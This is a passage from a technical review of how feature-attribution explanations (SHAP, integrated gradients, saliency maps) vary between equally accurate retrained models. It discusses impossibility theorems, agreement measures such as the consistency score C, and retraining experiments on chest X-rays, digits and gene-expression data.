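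The division of the total between features can still change. Adding the ripple $0.01\sin(500(x_1 - x_2))$ to the model $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ again changes the output by at most 0.01 on every input. For a patient at (1, 1) and a reference of (0, 0), the path runs along the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the ripple is zero but has a slope of 5 in $x_1$ and −5 in $x_2$. The integrated gradients therefore change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 5.5 and −4.5, although both pairs add up to 1.

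The SHAP values would hardly change. Each one is an average of differences between model outputs, so if two models differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on all the inputs SHAP uses, their exact Shapley values with the same background patients can differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, which is 0.02 here. Integrated gradients have no such guarantee. However, the guarantee for SHAP requires the models to agree within $\varepsilon$ on every input that SHAP constructs, and many of those inputs do not resemble any patient.

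### Running the model on unrealistic inputs

SHAP replaces some of a patient's values with those of background patients, which can produce impossible inputs. Suppose a model predicts risk from systolic blood pressure (while the heart contracts) and diastolic pressure (between beats). The patient has a pressure of 90/60, and the only background patient has 170/100. Besides these two readings, SHAP also runs the model on the two mixtures of them. One mixture is 90/100, which is impossible because diastolic pressure is by definition the lower of the two.

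| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the patient, 90/60 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Output for the background patient, 170/100 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Output for the mixture 170/60 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output for the impossible mixture 90/100 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shapley value of systolic pressure | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Shapley value of diastolic pressure | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The Shapley value of systolic pressure is the average effect of changing it from 170 to 90, once with diastolic pressure at 100 and once with it at 60. These effects are 0.6 and 0.3 in model A, which average 0.45, and 0 and 0.3 in model B, which average 0.15. The models agree on every possible patient in the table, but the ranking of the features reverses because the models differ on one input that no test set could contain, a systolic pressure of 90 with a diastolic pressure of 100.

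Training does little to constrain a network's output on inputs unlike the training data, because the training error is calculated only on the training examples. The output on other inputs depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights and the path training took. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this as an objection to Shapley methods, speculating that feature combinations unlike anything in the training data could produce artefacts.

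Integrated gradients avoid these mixtures, but the darkened X-rays on the path from a black reference image also look unlike real ones. Training with random changes in brightness might make the network's behaviour on some of them more predictable. Even when every point on the path is realistic, as on the line $x_1 = x_2$ above, each gradient describes the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed. If the features always change together in real patients, the training data don't test that effect.

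SHAP can instead fill in missing features only with values that fit the known ones, which would exclude a blood pressure of 90/100. However, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that this version can give large attributions to completely irrelevant features.

### How much explanations can change in theory

In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), Anders, Pasliev and colleagues proved that two classifiers can agree on all the data and have almost entirely different gradients. Their proof assumes that the data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input. A chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs, but most combinations of pixel values look nothing like a chest. If real X-rays varied in only 50 independent ways, they would lie on a 50-dimensional surface.

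Let $d$ be the dimension of the surface and $D$ the number of inputs. By the theorem, for any classifier with bounded gradients and any chosen heatmap, there is another classifier with the same output everywhere on the surface, and therefore the same training and test errors. Its gradient map matches the chosen heatmap with a mean squared error of at most $d/D$, on a scale where scores run from −0.5 to 0.5. In the proof, the new classifier keeps the original gradient in the $d$ directions along the surface, since changing it there would change the predictions, and matches the chosen heatmap in the other $D - d$ directions. Only the first $d$ directions contribute error, of at most 1 each. In the X-ray example the limit is 0.001, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03 per pixel.

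The theorem covers plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation. It does not cover integrated gradients, for which Anders and colleagues have only experimental evidence. They trained networks on small images so that the heatmaps showed the number 42, while accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent.

They did this deliberately, which is very different from changing a random seed. Still, they note that training doesn't determine the gradients pointing away from the data, so these are essentially random. In the same way, training left part of a linear model's starting weights unchanged. But real X-rays contain noise in every pixel, so they do not lie exactly on a thin surface, and training probably constrains those directions weakly rather than not at all. The theorem therefore shows that equally accurate models can have different heatmaps,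 but it gives no estimate of how much retraining changes a heatmap.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, a feature's attribution can be any number, whatever the model's response to small changes in that feature around a patient's value. For every combination of response and number, some model has both. This holds for integrated gradients, SHAP and any other method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

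To see why, suppose two models each use a single feature and both output 0.6 for every value near the patient's, but at the reference input the first outputs 0.6 and the second 0.1. By completeness, the feature's attribution is 0 in the first model and 0.5 in the second, although neither model responds to small changes around the patient's value.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously and that the reference or background data include values outside the patient's neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of models includes certain piecewise linear functions, as sufficiently large ReLU networks do. If both assumptions hold, no rule based only on these attributions can beat random guessing in the worst case at determining how a model responds locally. The theorem does not give the probability of such a case.

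It also does not require the two models to be equally accurate. With a single feature and real background patients, the two models' attributions can differ only if their average predictions differ, so at most one model can have the right average risk. Anders and colleagues' theorem is closer to retraining, because its two models make the same predictions on the data.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks with different seeds on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. A gradient correctly describes how its own model responds to a very small change, but training may do little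 to determine that response.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of collinear features, which carry nearly the same information, can be faithful, stable and complete at once if the Rashomon set contains models that use those features differently. For example, if one model relies more on haemoglobin and another more on haematocrit, a faithful ranking has to change between them. Using the same ranking for both would mean getting one model wrong or leaving the two features unranked. The Lean proof checker has verified the proof, so a logical error is unlikely. Whether the models for a particular clinical task differ in this way has to be tested by experiment.

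### When the predicted class is the same

Some of the disagreement between explanations could reflect different predictions. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, tried to remove this effect by comparing SHAP values only for cases that all the models put in the same class. The main experiment used four types of tree-based model and logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets, including diabetes and heart disease. The rank correlation between two models' orderings of the features averaged 0.676 for pairs of tree-based models, but only 0.415 for a tree-based model and logistic regression.

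There is a structural reason for this. A linear model's SHAP value for lactate is the same whatever the patient's age. A tree can learn that a high lactate matters more in older patients, and its SHAP value for lactate then depends on age. A smaller experiment added neural networks:

| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
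| Network and network | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Network and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Network and linear | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The class of model clearly affects SHAP agreement, but Thackshanaramana concludes that it matters instead of training noise. The network results do not support this conclusion, because two networks agreed with each other only slightly better than a network agreed with a tree. Thackshanaramana attributes this to the randomness of network training and acknowledges it as a limitation.

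The experiment meant to rule out training noise is also weak. The study retrained XGBoost, a tree-based method, on fixed data with new seeds and found a correlation of 1.000. But it reports using XGBoost's default settings, which do not sample patients or features at random, so changing the seed has no effect.

The study also treated two predictions as the same if they fell in the same class. With a threshold of 50 per cent, risks of 51 and 99 per cent count as agreement. The study used one SHAP algorithm for trees and another for logistic regression, which may have widened the gap between the two types of model. When it used LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case, the gap on five datasets was 0.078, compared with 0.261 for SHAP in the main experiment.

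### Five model seeds and five explainer seeds

Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, directly compared the effects of retraining and explainer noise, using data from four online courses rather than clinical data. Recurrent networks used students' clicks to predict who would pass. For each course, Swamy trained five networks with different seeds and explained their predictions for the same 100 students. She then repeated the explanations for the most accurate network with five explainer seeds.

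The five networks were similarly accurate, but their importance scores varied widely. In one course, the time a student spent on videos in week 10 scored 0.00 in one network and 0.34 in another. Changing the explainer seed had much less effect than changing the network, and in two courses it had almost none.

Hwang and colleagues used SHAP and found that explainer noise changed explanations more than retraining did on their larger datasets. Swamy used the contrastive explanation method, which searches for a small change to a student's record that would alter the prediction and scores features by the changes needed. That search probably involves much less randomness than SHAP's sampling, so her result does not show that explainer noise is negligible for SHAP and does not necessarily contradict theirs.

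## How agreement between explanations is measured

Swamy could use the scores of a single feature to show that her networks disagreed. But an X-ray heatmap has tens of thousands of scores, and a study may cover hundreds of patients and many pairs of models, so researchers need to summarise agreement in a single number. They have many ways of doing this, and two explanations can look almost identical by one measure and unrelated by another.

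### The consistency score C

Watson and colleagues proposed a score that depends on whether a simple classifier can tell two models' explanations apart. They calculate it in five steps:

1. Take two trained versions of a model, $a$ and $b$, and compute an explanation from each for every test image.
2. Label every explanation with the version it came from, and train a logistic regression to predict this label from the attribution scores.
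3. Measure the accuracy $M_{(a,b)}$ of the logistic regression by ten-fold cross-validation, which means training it on nine tenths of the explanations, testing it on the rest, and repeating this until every tenth has served as the test.
4. Convert the accuracy into separability, $2\,|M_{(a,b)} - 0.5|$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.
5. Average the separability over all pairs of versions and subtract the result from 1.

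With $\alpha$ as the number of pairs, the score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)} 2\,\big|M_{(a,b)} - 0.5\big|$$

Watson and colleagues call $M$ the training accuracy, but cross-validation measures accuracy on held-out explanations. This matters because a logistic regression on 50,176 pixels can separate almost any two small sets of training examples, even when they don't differ systematically.

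The paper illustrates the score with SHAP values from four small convolutional networks that classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection, and differed only in their random seeds. The table also shows two other measures that Watson and colleagues tried. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two probability distributions, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Both range from 0, for identical distributions, to 1.

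| Seeds | Classifier accuracy $M$ | Separability | Jensen-Shannon | Kolmogorov-Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 12303 | 0.973 | 0.946 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 1 and 15135 | 0.978 | 0.956 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 1 and 16959 | 0.975 | 0.950 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 12303 and 15135 | 0.979 | 0.958 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 12303 and 16959 | 0.974 | 0.948 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 15135 and 16959 | 0.975 | 0.950 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

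The average accuracy is 0.976 and the average separability is 0.951, so $C$ is about 0.05. Comparing a network with itself gave an accuracy of 0.5, so $C$ was 1.

For the oedema classifier, the paper reports a $C$ of 0.33 with SHAP. This means that the average separability was 0.67 and the average accuracy was $0.5 + 0.67/2$, or about 83 per cent, so the logistic regression could tell which network had produced a heatmap about five times out of six. It does not mean that a third of the explanations agreed. The proportion of patients with identical heatmaps from both networks could have been zero, and was at most about a third, because a classifier gives identical heatmaps the same label and so gets one of the two wrong.

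$C$ also falls slightly short of 1 when two models' explanations have identical distributions. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) shows that if two samples come from the same distribution, the accuracy on $n$ held-out examples is approximately normal with mean 0.5 and variance $1/(4n)$. Because of the absolute value, accuracies below 0.5 also count as separability, so the average separability in this case is about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 held-out explanations, $C$ would average about 0.92.

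### How C can mislead

The classifier version of $C$ is a classifier two-sample test, which *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) lists as a way to measure how similar two datasets are. The test pools and shuffles both samples, then checks whether a classifier can tell which sample each example came from. It can detect a difference between two collections of explanations, but it doesn't account for which patient each explanation belongs to or measure how large the difference is.

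Suppose every X-ray in a collection has the same white pixel in one corner. Network A gives this pixel an attribution of 0.000 for every patient, and network B gives it 0.001. Attributions over the lungs reach 0.5 and are identical in both networks. The two heatmaps look the same to a person, but a classifier can identify the network from the corner pixel alone, so its accuracy can reach 100 per cent and $C$ can fall to 0. A penalty on large weights might prevent this if the scores keep their original scale. But analysts often rescale every pixel to the same spread before logistic regression, and the corner pixel then becomes the most useful one in the image for telling the networks apart.

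The opposite error is also possible, where $C$ is 1 even though every patient's explanation has been reversed. Suppose network B reverses the sign of every attribution, so that whatever raised a patient's risk in network A lowers it in network B. If A's attributions are symmetric around zero, then for every patient with attributions of (0.4, −0.1) there is another with (−0.4, 0.1), and reversing the signs only swaps their explanations. Both networks then produce the same collection of explanations, so no classifier can do better than guess, and $C$ is 1.

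Two models with the same predictions could not behave like this under a complete method such as SHAP, unless each patient's attributions added up to zero. But $C$ can also fail when the predictions are the same, as it does for the two models with identical lab values. For a patient whose shared lab value is $x$, run A's attributions are $(1.1x, -0.1x)$ and run B's are $(0.1x, 0.9x)$. If $x$ is symmetric around zero, so are both sets of attributions, and reversing the signs of a logistic regression's weights doesn't change its error. Because the error function is convex, the best weights are zero, which leaves the classifier unable to distinguish the runs. Apart from sampling noise, $C$ is therefore 1, even though the two runs give their largest attributions to different lab values in every patient. A more flexible classifier could separate the runs because their attributions lie along different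 lines, so the value of $C$ depends on the choice of classifier.

Watson and colleagues' low scores can't be due to this failure, since their classifiers succeeded. The corner-pixel example is more relevant to those scores. The changes they mapped over the lungs and heart suggest that the classifier could use more than a trivial offset, but $C$ does not measure how large those changes were.

The paper's general definition would avoid both problems. It defines separability as

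$$S_{(a,b)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(e_i^a,\, e_i^b\big)$$

where $e_i^a$ and $e_i^b$ are the two models' explanations of patient $i$, and $D$ measures how different they are. This compares explanations patient by patient. With a correlation-based distance as $D$, the corner pixel would hardly matter, and reversing every sign would give the largest possible difference. The classifier version is not a special case of this formula, because a classifier's accuracy is a property of the whole collection and gives no value of $D$ for a single patient.

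Watson and colleagues chose the classifier because they considered measures such as cosine similarity too insensitive to small but important changes. They were reluctant to use the Jensen-Shannon divergence because estimating each distribution can introduce errors. They set aside the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test because all its p-values rounded to zero, so they could not tell which pairs differed more. That is a good reason not to use the p-values, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic does measure the size of a difference. In the MNIST table it puts the six pairs in the same order as the Jensen-Shannon divergence does (before rounding), with seeds 1 and 16959 clearly the closest. The classifier's accuracy for that pair is middling. All its accuracies are within 0.006 of each other and close to the maximum, so it hardly distinguishes between the pairs.

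Cross-validation can also mislead if it ignores that the explanations are paired by patient. If one of a patient's two explanations is in the training part and the other, nearly identical one is in the test part, a flexible classifier will tend to assign the second to the wrong model. Accuracy can then fall below 0.5, which the formula counts as separability. Keeping both of a patient's explanations in the same fold prevents this.

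### Comparing two explanations of one patient

Measures that directly compare a patient's two explanations can also disagree. The following invented SHAP values are for a patient whose predicted risk is 0.40 above the average in both models.

| Feature | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Age | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Heart rate | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| Creatinine | 0.030 | 0.030 |
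| Sodium | 0.028 | 0.032 |
| Platelets | 0.026 | 0.034 |

In both models' explanations, lactate accounts for most of the risk and the other five features share the rest almost evenly, but those five are ranked in opposite orders.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Size of the attributions | 0.998 |
| Spearman rank correlation | Order of all features | −0.14 |
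| Top-3 overlap | Features in both top-three lists | 1 of 3 |
| Jaccard similarity, top 3 | Shared features as a share of all features in either list | 0.20 |
| Kuncheva index, top 3 | Overlap compared with chance | −0.33 |
| Rank-biased overlap | Order, with the top ranks counting most | 0.79 |

The Pearson correlation is almost perfect because lactate dominates it, while the rank correlation gives the trivial differences between the other features as much weight as the gap between lactate and the rest. A doctor would see the same explanation twice on a bar chart, but would see two of the reasons change in a top-three list. The appropriate measure therefore depends on how the explanation will be displayed.

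The same problem is worse in a heatmap, where most pixels may have attributions close to zero and be ranked mostly by noise. Rank correlation can then be low even though the bright regions match, while a few very bright pixels that match can make Pearson correlation high. Two low-resolution maps are also more likely to correlate strongly by chance than two pixel-level maps. A Grad-CAM heatmap from DenseNet-121, for example, has 50,176 pixels but only 49 independent values.

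Top-$k$ overlap, the number of features that two lists of length $k$ share, is easy to understand and has been in use for some time. Madhyastha and Jain compared the top-scoring words from networks with different seeds in 2019, and the words differed between seeds with all three of the explanation methods they tried. The disadvantage of raw overlap is that long lists share features by chance. The Kuncheva index, named after the computer scientist Ludmila Kuncheva, corrects for this:

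$$K = \frac{r - k^2/n}{k - k^2/n} = \frac{rn - k^2}{k(n-k)}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of features, $r$ is the number the two lists share, and $k^2/n$ is the number two random lists would share on average. The index is 1 for identical lists, about 0 for random ones, and negative when the overlap is smaller than chance. Suppose two models' top-ten lists share six features. If the models have 20 features, random lists would share five on average, and the index is $(6 \times 20 - 100)/(10 \times 10) = 0.20$. If they have 1,000 features, random lists would share 0.1, and the index is $(6 \times 1000 - 100)/(10 \times 990) = 0.60$.

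Analysts usually pick the top features by absolute value, so top-$k$ measures can miss a change of sign. If model B in the table gave lactate an attribution of −0.250, the top-three overlap would stay the same, but the Pearson correlation would fall to about −1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can also miss a change of sign between two heatmaps, because it requires positive scores that add up to 1, and researchers usually get these by discarding the signs.

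For images, researchers also use structural similarity, a measure from image processing. It compares two heatmaps in one small window at a time:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

In each window, $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the mean scores of the two maps, $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are their variances, and $\sigma_{ab}$ is their covariance. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows. Unlike correlation, it accounts for spatial pattern, but a window that is blank in both maps gets the maximum score of 1. If 80 per cent of the windows are blank in both maps and the maps have nothing in common in the rest, the average is still about 0.8.

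Coarse summaries of heatmaps can be more repeatable than the heatmaps themselves. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes a method that divides images into regions, scores each region's contribution, and correlates these scores between models trained in different ways. The correlations changed little when the researchers retrained the models with new seeds, although they acknowledge that individual attribution maps vary with the seed. Stable correlations can support a claim about what a type of model relies on, but they don't make one patient's heatmap more repeatable.

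### Combining patients and models

After choosing a measure, a researcher still has to combine its values for many patients and models. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a score called ERI-M. It keeps the patient fixed and averages the change in attributions from each model to the next:

$$\text{average change} = \frac{d(e^1, e^2) + d(e^2, e^3) + \cdots + d(e^{K-1}, e^K)}{K-1}$$

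Here $K$ is the number of models, $e^k$ is the explanation from model $k$, and $d$ is a distance. ERI-M is close to 1 when the average change is small. Unlike $C$, it would detect a patient whose explanation had reversed. The paper proposes it both for successive versions of one model, which have a natural order, and for retraining runs with different seeds, which do not. For retraining runs, the result depends on the order in which the analyst lists them. If two of four runs give explanation P, the other two give Q, and the distance between P and Q is 1, the average change is 1 for the order P, Q, P, Q but one third for P, P, Q, Q. Averaging over all six pairs gives two thirds in either case.

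Every model should also be explained on the same patients. *The Attribution Impossibility* counts how many pairs of features swap order between models trained with different seeds. When each seed also had its own split into training and test data, 37 per cent of pairs were unstable, compared with 23 per cent when 50 models shared one split. The paper attributes the difference to the change of test patients, but a new split also changes the training patients, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

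An explainer can give different explanations of the same model each time it runs, so studies need to control for this noise separately. Hwang and colleagues, for example, used separate seeds for the model and the explainer. Disagreement between the explanations of retrained models is evidence about retraining only to the extent that it exceeds the disagreement between repeated explanations of one model.

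In one set of experiments on explainer noise, whether there seemed to be a problem depended on the choice of measure. SHAP was run five times on a fixed model, each time with a different sample of 100 background records, and all ten pairs of runs were compared for each case. By Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of attributions, almost no pair exceeded the reference level for random disagreement. But for one type of neural network, the top three features changed in 24 to 49 per cent of comparisons, depending on the dataset. On the credit dataset, which had the highest figure, the top feature changed in 43 per cent of comparisons, so the disagreement was not just features swapping third and fourth place. On the small diabetes dataset, the top feature changed in only 6 per cent.

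These reference levels are meant to show whether a disagreement is large. For Euclidean distance, Hwang and colleagues simulate pairs of explanations that each divide a total of 0.4 among the features at random, with most of it going to a few dominant ones. The two explanations in the six-feature example above are 0.013 apart, well below the lowest reference level from this simulation, which would be about 0.12. For rankings, they use the Mallows model, in which two lists are random variations on one shared order, and a list is less likely the more pairs of features it has in a different order from the shared one.

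Neither reference level is a test of statistical significance, as the paper acknowledges. Hwang and colleagues chose the settings of both simulations to roughly match the SHAP values they had observed, so the comparison is partly circular. The ranking reference also had no practical effect on the top-three results. For one dataset, its Jaccard distance (1 minus the similarity) was 0.298, while replacing just one of three features gives a distance of 0.5. Any change in the top three therefore exceeded the reference, and the percentages above reflect how often the top three changed at all.

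High agreement does not show that an explanation is accurate, either. Summarising the background records as a few typical cases made SHAP much more repeatable in these experiments. But on the credit dataset, the top three features then differed from those computed with the full background in 78 to 90 per cent of comparisons.

### Whether the explanations form groups

Average similarity can be the same whether all the models disagree a little or they fall into opposing groups. Suppose nine of ten retrained networks give one explanation and the tenth gives its exact opposite. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for attributions pointing in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, is 1 for 36 of the 45 pairs and −1 for the other nine, so the average is 0.6. Ten networks with a similarity of 0.6 between every pair would have the same average, although none of them reverses another's explanation.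 A researcher has to look at the individual similarities to tell these cases apart.

Bensmail looked for such groups among 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. She split the patients into training and test sets in 100 ways, and for each split fitted one model at each of 100 strengths of weight penalty. The penalty gives each model a single best solution, so the random seed had no effect, and models from the same split differed only because of the penalty's strength. Each model's explanation was its average attribution over 200 test patients.

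Models with strong and weak penalties differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly penalised models and in none for weakly penalised ones. A standard clustering algorithm found two groups in every split when LIME was the attribution method. With SHAP, it found three groups in 56 splits, two in 19 and four or more in 25, and the quality of the grouping was almost the same with three, four or five groups. Bensmail concludes that the explanations change gradually as the penalty changes, and that the number of groups depends on the attribution method.

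Averaging can hide information even when there are no separate groups. Bensmail simulated 50 analysts who each fitted models over a conventional range of penalties, averaged the explanations and reported the top 50 genes. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the reports, because most of the range consisted of weakly penalised models. For 43 of the 50 analysts, the list combined genes from both ends of the range more fully than any model they had fitted, so it would not have described any of those models.

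Bensmail also retrained boosted trees and a deep network on these data with new seeds. The boosted trees mostly gave a single explanation. Most runs of the deep network gave similar attributions, but a minority gave attributions with the opposite sign, much like the tenth network in the example above. Part of this reversal may arise because the attributions were for the network's score for one of the two classes, whereas its prediction depends on the difference between the two scores. One score can fall while the difference rises, so a reversed explanation of that score need not mean that the network uses the genes in the opposite way.

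## What retraining experiments found on medical images

Watson and colleagues devised the score C to measure how much the explanations of a chest X-ray classifier depend on chance in training. They used MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays, and kept the 77,483 with a label for oedema, which a text-processing tool had extracted from radiologists' reports. Of these, 47.2 per cent were positive. The classifier was a pretrained DenseNet-121, whose starting weights came from earlier training on another task. The researchers trained it repeatedly with different random seeds and image orders, but kept the training and test sets the same.

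The experiments on MNIST digits covered many more designs because those networks are quick to train. They also varied the dropout rate, which changes the training procedure and not just its randomness, but this made about as much difference as a new seed.

| Model | Images | Attribution method | Comparisons | Accuracy | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | SHAP | 6 | 75.7% | 0.333 |
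| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | Integrated gradients | 6 | 75.7% | 0.168 |
| Ensemble of three DenseNet-121s | X-rays | SHAP | 4 | 80.8% | 0.337 |
| Single networks, five designs | Digits | SHAP | 6 to 12 | 95.0–99.4% | 0–0.067 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | Digits | SHAP | 6 | 99.1% | 0.219 |
| Support vector machine | Digits | SHAP | 10 | 94.1% | 0.944 |

### The X-ray results

The average consistency of about 33 per cent that the paper's abstract reports for deep networks covers only SHAP explanations of X-rays. With integrated gradients, consistency was half as high, so a logistic regression could identify which network had produced a heatmap about 92 per cent of the time.

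The integrated gradients result is more convincing than the SHAP result. SHAP's random sampling could have caused some of the differences between networks, and the paper doesn't report rerunning SHAP on an unchanged network to measure this. Integrated gradients involve no sampling once the reference input is fixed, so sampling noise cannot be why two networks' maps were so easy to tell apart.

The four trained networks provide only six pairwise comparisons, so the X-ray evidence rests on very few training runs. The networks also misclassified one patient in four. Two classifiers with that error rate could disagree on up to half of the patients, and C does not correct for this disagreement. Some of the heatmaps may therefore have differed because the predictions did. The paper's description of where in the image the attributions changed comes from three randomly chosen X-rays and one pair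 of networks.

Combining three networks by vote raised accuracy by five percentage points but barely changed C. The results table gives the ensemble's C as 0.337 overall and 0.367 for changes of seed. These should be equal, because the overall figure includes only changes of seed, so one is presumably a misprint, though neither is much above 0.333.

### Digits and the support vector machine

High accuracy does not guarantee a high C. The digit networks were far more accurate than the X-ray networks, yet their explanations were even easier to tell apart. ResNet18, which has many more weights than there were training examples, had a C of 0 at an accuracy of 99.4 per cent.

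These results do not show that explanations are more stable on X-rays than on digits. The X-ray networks were pretrained, so they probably started with identical weights in nearly every layer, which may have kept them more alike. It is also harder to train a logistic regression on an X-ray's 50,176 pixel scores than on a digit's 784, and C goes up if the regression learns less well.

The support vector machine scored 0.944, and Watson and colleagues conclude that such models are immune to the problem. Convexity is a good reason to expect this, as the earlier example with two lab values showed. But they tested the support vector machine only on digits, so there is no X-ray score to compare with the network's 0.333. Its accuracy also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. If every run had converged to the same boundary, accuracy would have been identical. C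 could also have missed real differences, as it does for the two lab models.

### Inside the retrained networks

Watson and colleagues compared retrained networks layer by layer to see where they diverge, using a method called SVCCA. SVCCA describes each unit by its responses to a set of images, reduces each layer to its main patterns of response, and finds the combinations of patterns that correlate best between two networks. It treats two layers as identical if they differ only in the order of their units.

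In digit networks trained with different seeds, the last layers were very similar, while the convolutional layers had little in common. Watson and colleagues take this to be why retrained networks perform equally well but have different explanations. The results are consistent with that view, but similar last layers were to be expected, since training pushes all the networks towards the same ten labels. Networks with different inner layers can also have the same SHAP values, because these depend only on the function a network computes.

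Watson and colleagues also checked whether standard measures of explanation quality could detect the inconsistency. Infidelity is the error in using the attributions to predict how the output changes when the input changes. Sensitivity is how much the explanation changes after a very small change to the input. Across the models, C had a correlation of 0.4 with infidelity and −0.3 with sensitivity. They call both correlations weak, conclude that quality measures cannot detect inconsistency, and use this to argue that the models are at fault, not the explainers. But if each of the nine models explained with SHAP counts as one point, a correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the data neither show a strong relationship nor rule one out.

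### Eight heatmap methods on chest X-rays

A year earlier, Arun, Gaw and colleagues had compared retrained networks patient by patient in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020; published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2021). They used 10,675 X-rays from a public dataset on pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and 14,863 from one on pneumonia. For each disease they trained two copies of the InceptionV3 network and one DenseNet-121, all starting from weights learned on everyday photographs.

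The researchers made heatmaps with eight methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, smoothed integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. XRAI adds up integrated gradients over regions of the image instead of single pixels.

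Arun and colleagues compared maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps. They called agreement between the two InceptionV3 copies repeatability, and agreement between InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 reproducibility. They used 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, as the lower baseline. The upper baseline was the agreement within pairs of networks trained to mark the disease directly, either U-Nets that outline pneumothorax or RetinaNets that draw boxes around pneumonia.

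| Comparison | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Two InceptionV3s, most similar maps | 0.643 (XRAI) | 0.836 (XRAI) |
| Two InceptionV3s, least similar maps | 0.176 (SmoothGrad) | 0.270 (SmoothGrad) |
| InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121, most similar maps | 0.487 (XRAI) | 0.754 (XRAI) |
| InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121, least similar maps | 0.169 (plain gradients) | 0.184 (SmoothGrad) |
| Two localisation networks | 0.976 (U-Net) | 0.802 (RetinaNet) |

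On pneumothorax, only XRAI and guided Grad-CAM had agreement above 0.5 between the two InceptionV3 copies, and no method did between InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121. On pneumonia, Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM and XRAI had agreement above 0.5 in both comparisons, while guided backpropagation did so only between the copies. Changing the architecture usually reduced agreement further, but for SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients on pneumothorax, the two copies agreed less with each other than with DenseNet-121.

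The methods differed widely in how much their maps changed after retraining, even though the networks and patients were the same. For pneumonia, the XRAI maps still looked much alike, while the SmoothGrad maps were almost unrelated. A little of SmoothGrad's disagreement may be noise from the method itself, but averaging over many noisy copies of each image should remove most of that.

Both baselines are hard to interpret. A structural similarity of 0.5 is an arbitrary threshold, and shared blank areas raise the score. This inflates the U-Net's score, because its output is blank everywhere except over the pneumothorax. The similarity between maps of different patients would have been a more informative baseline, because it shows how alike two maps are when they share only the method.

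In a separate test, Arun and colleagues measured how much heatmaps of two different X-rays resembled each other and used this as a baseline. They then replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the heatmaps' similarity to the originals fell below that baseline. XRAI's maps stayed above it even when every weight was random. A heatmap that hardly depends on the model will change little when the model is retrained, so XRAI's repeatability is probably largely due to both networks being given the same X-ray, and is weaker evidence that the networks themselves were similar.

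The choice of measure also affected which method agreed best. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) had used rank correlation in *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, a short paper on the same pneumonia data. By that measure, Grad-CAM, not XRAI, agreed best between architectures, and the two smoothed methods agreed least.

Arun and colleagues compared only one pair of InceptionV3 networks for each disease, so their results don't show how much another pair would have differed. They acknowledge that two models need not have the same explanation, but consider some agreement desirable.

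### Bone X-rays and a human baseline

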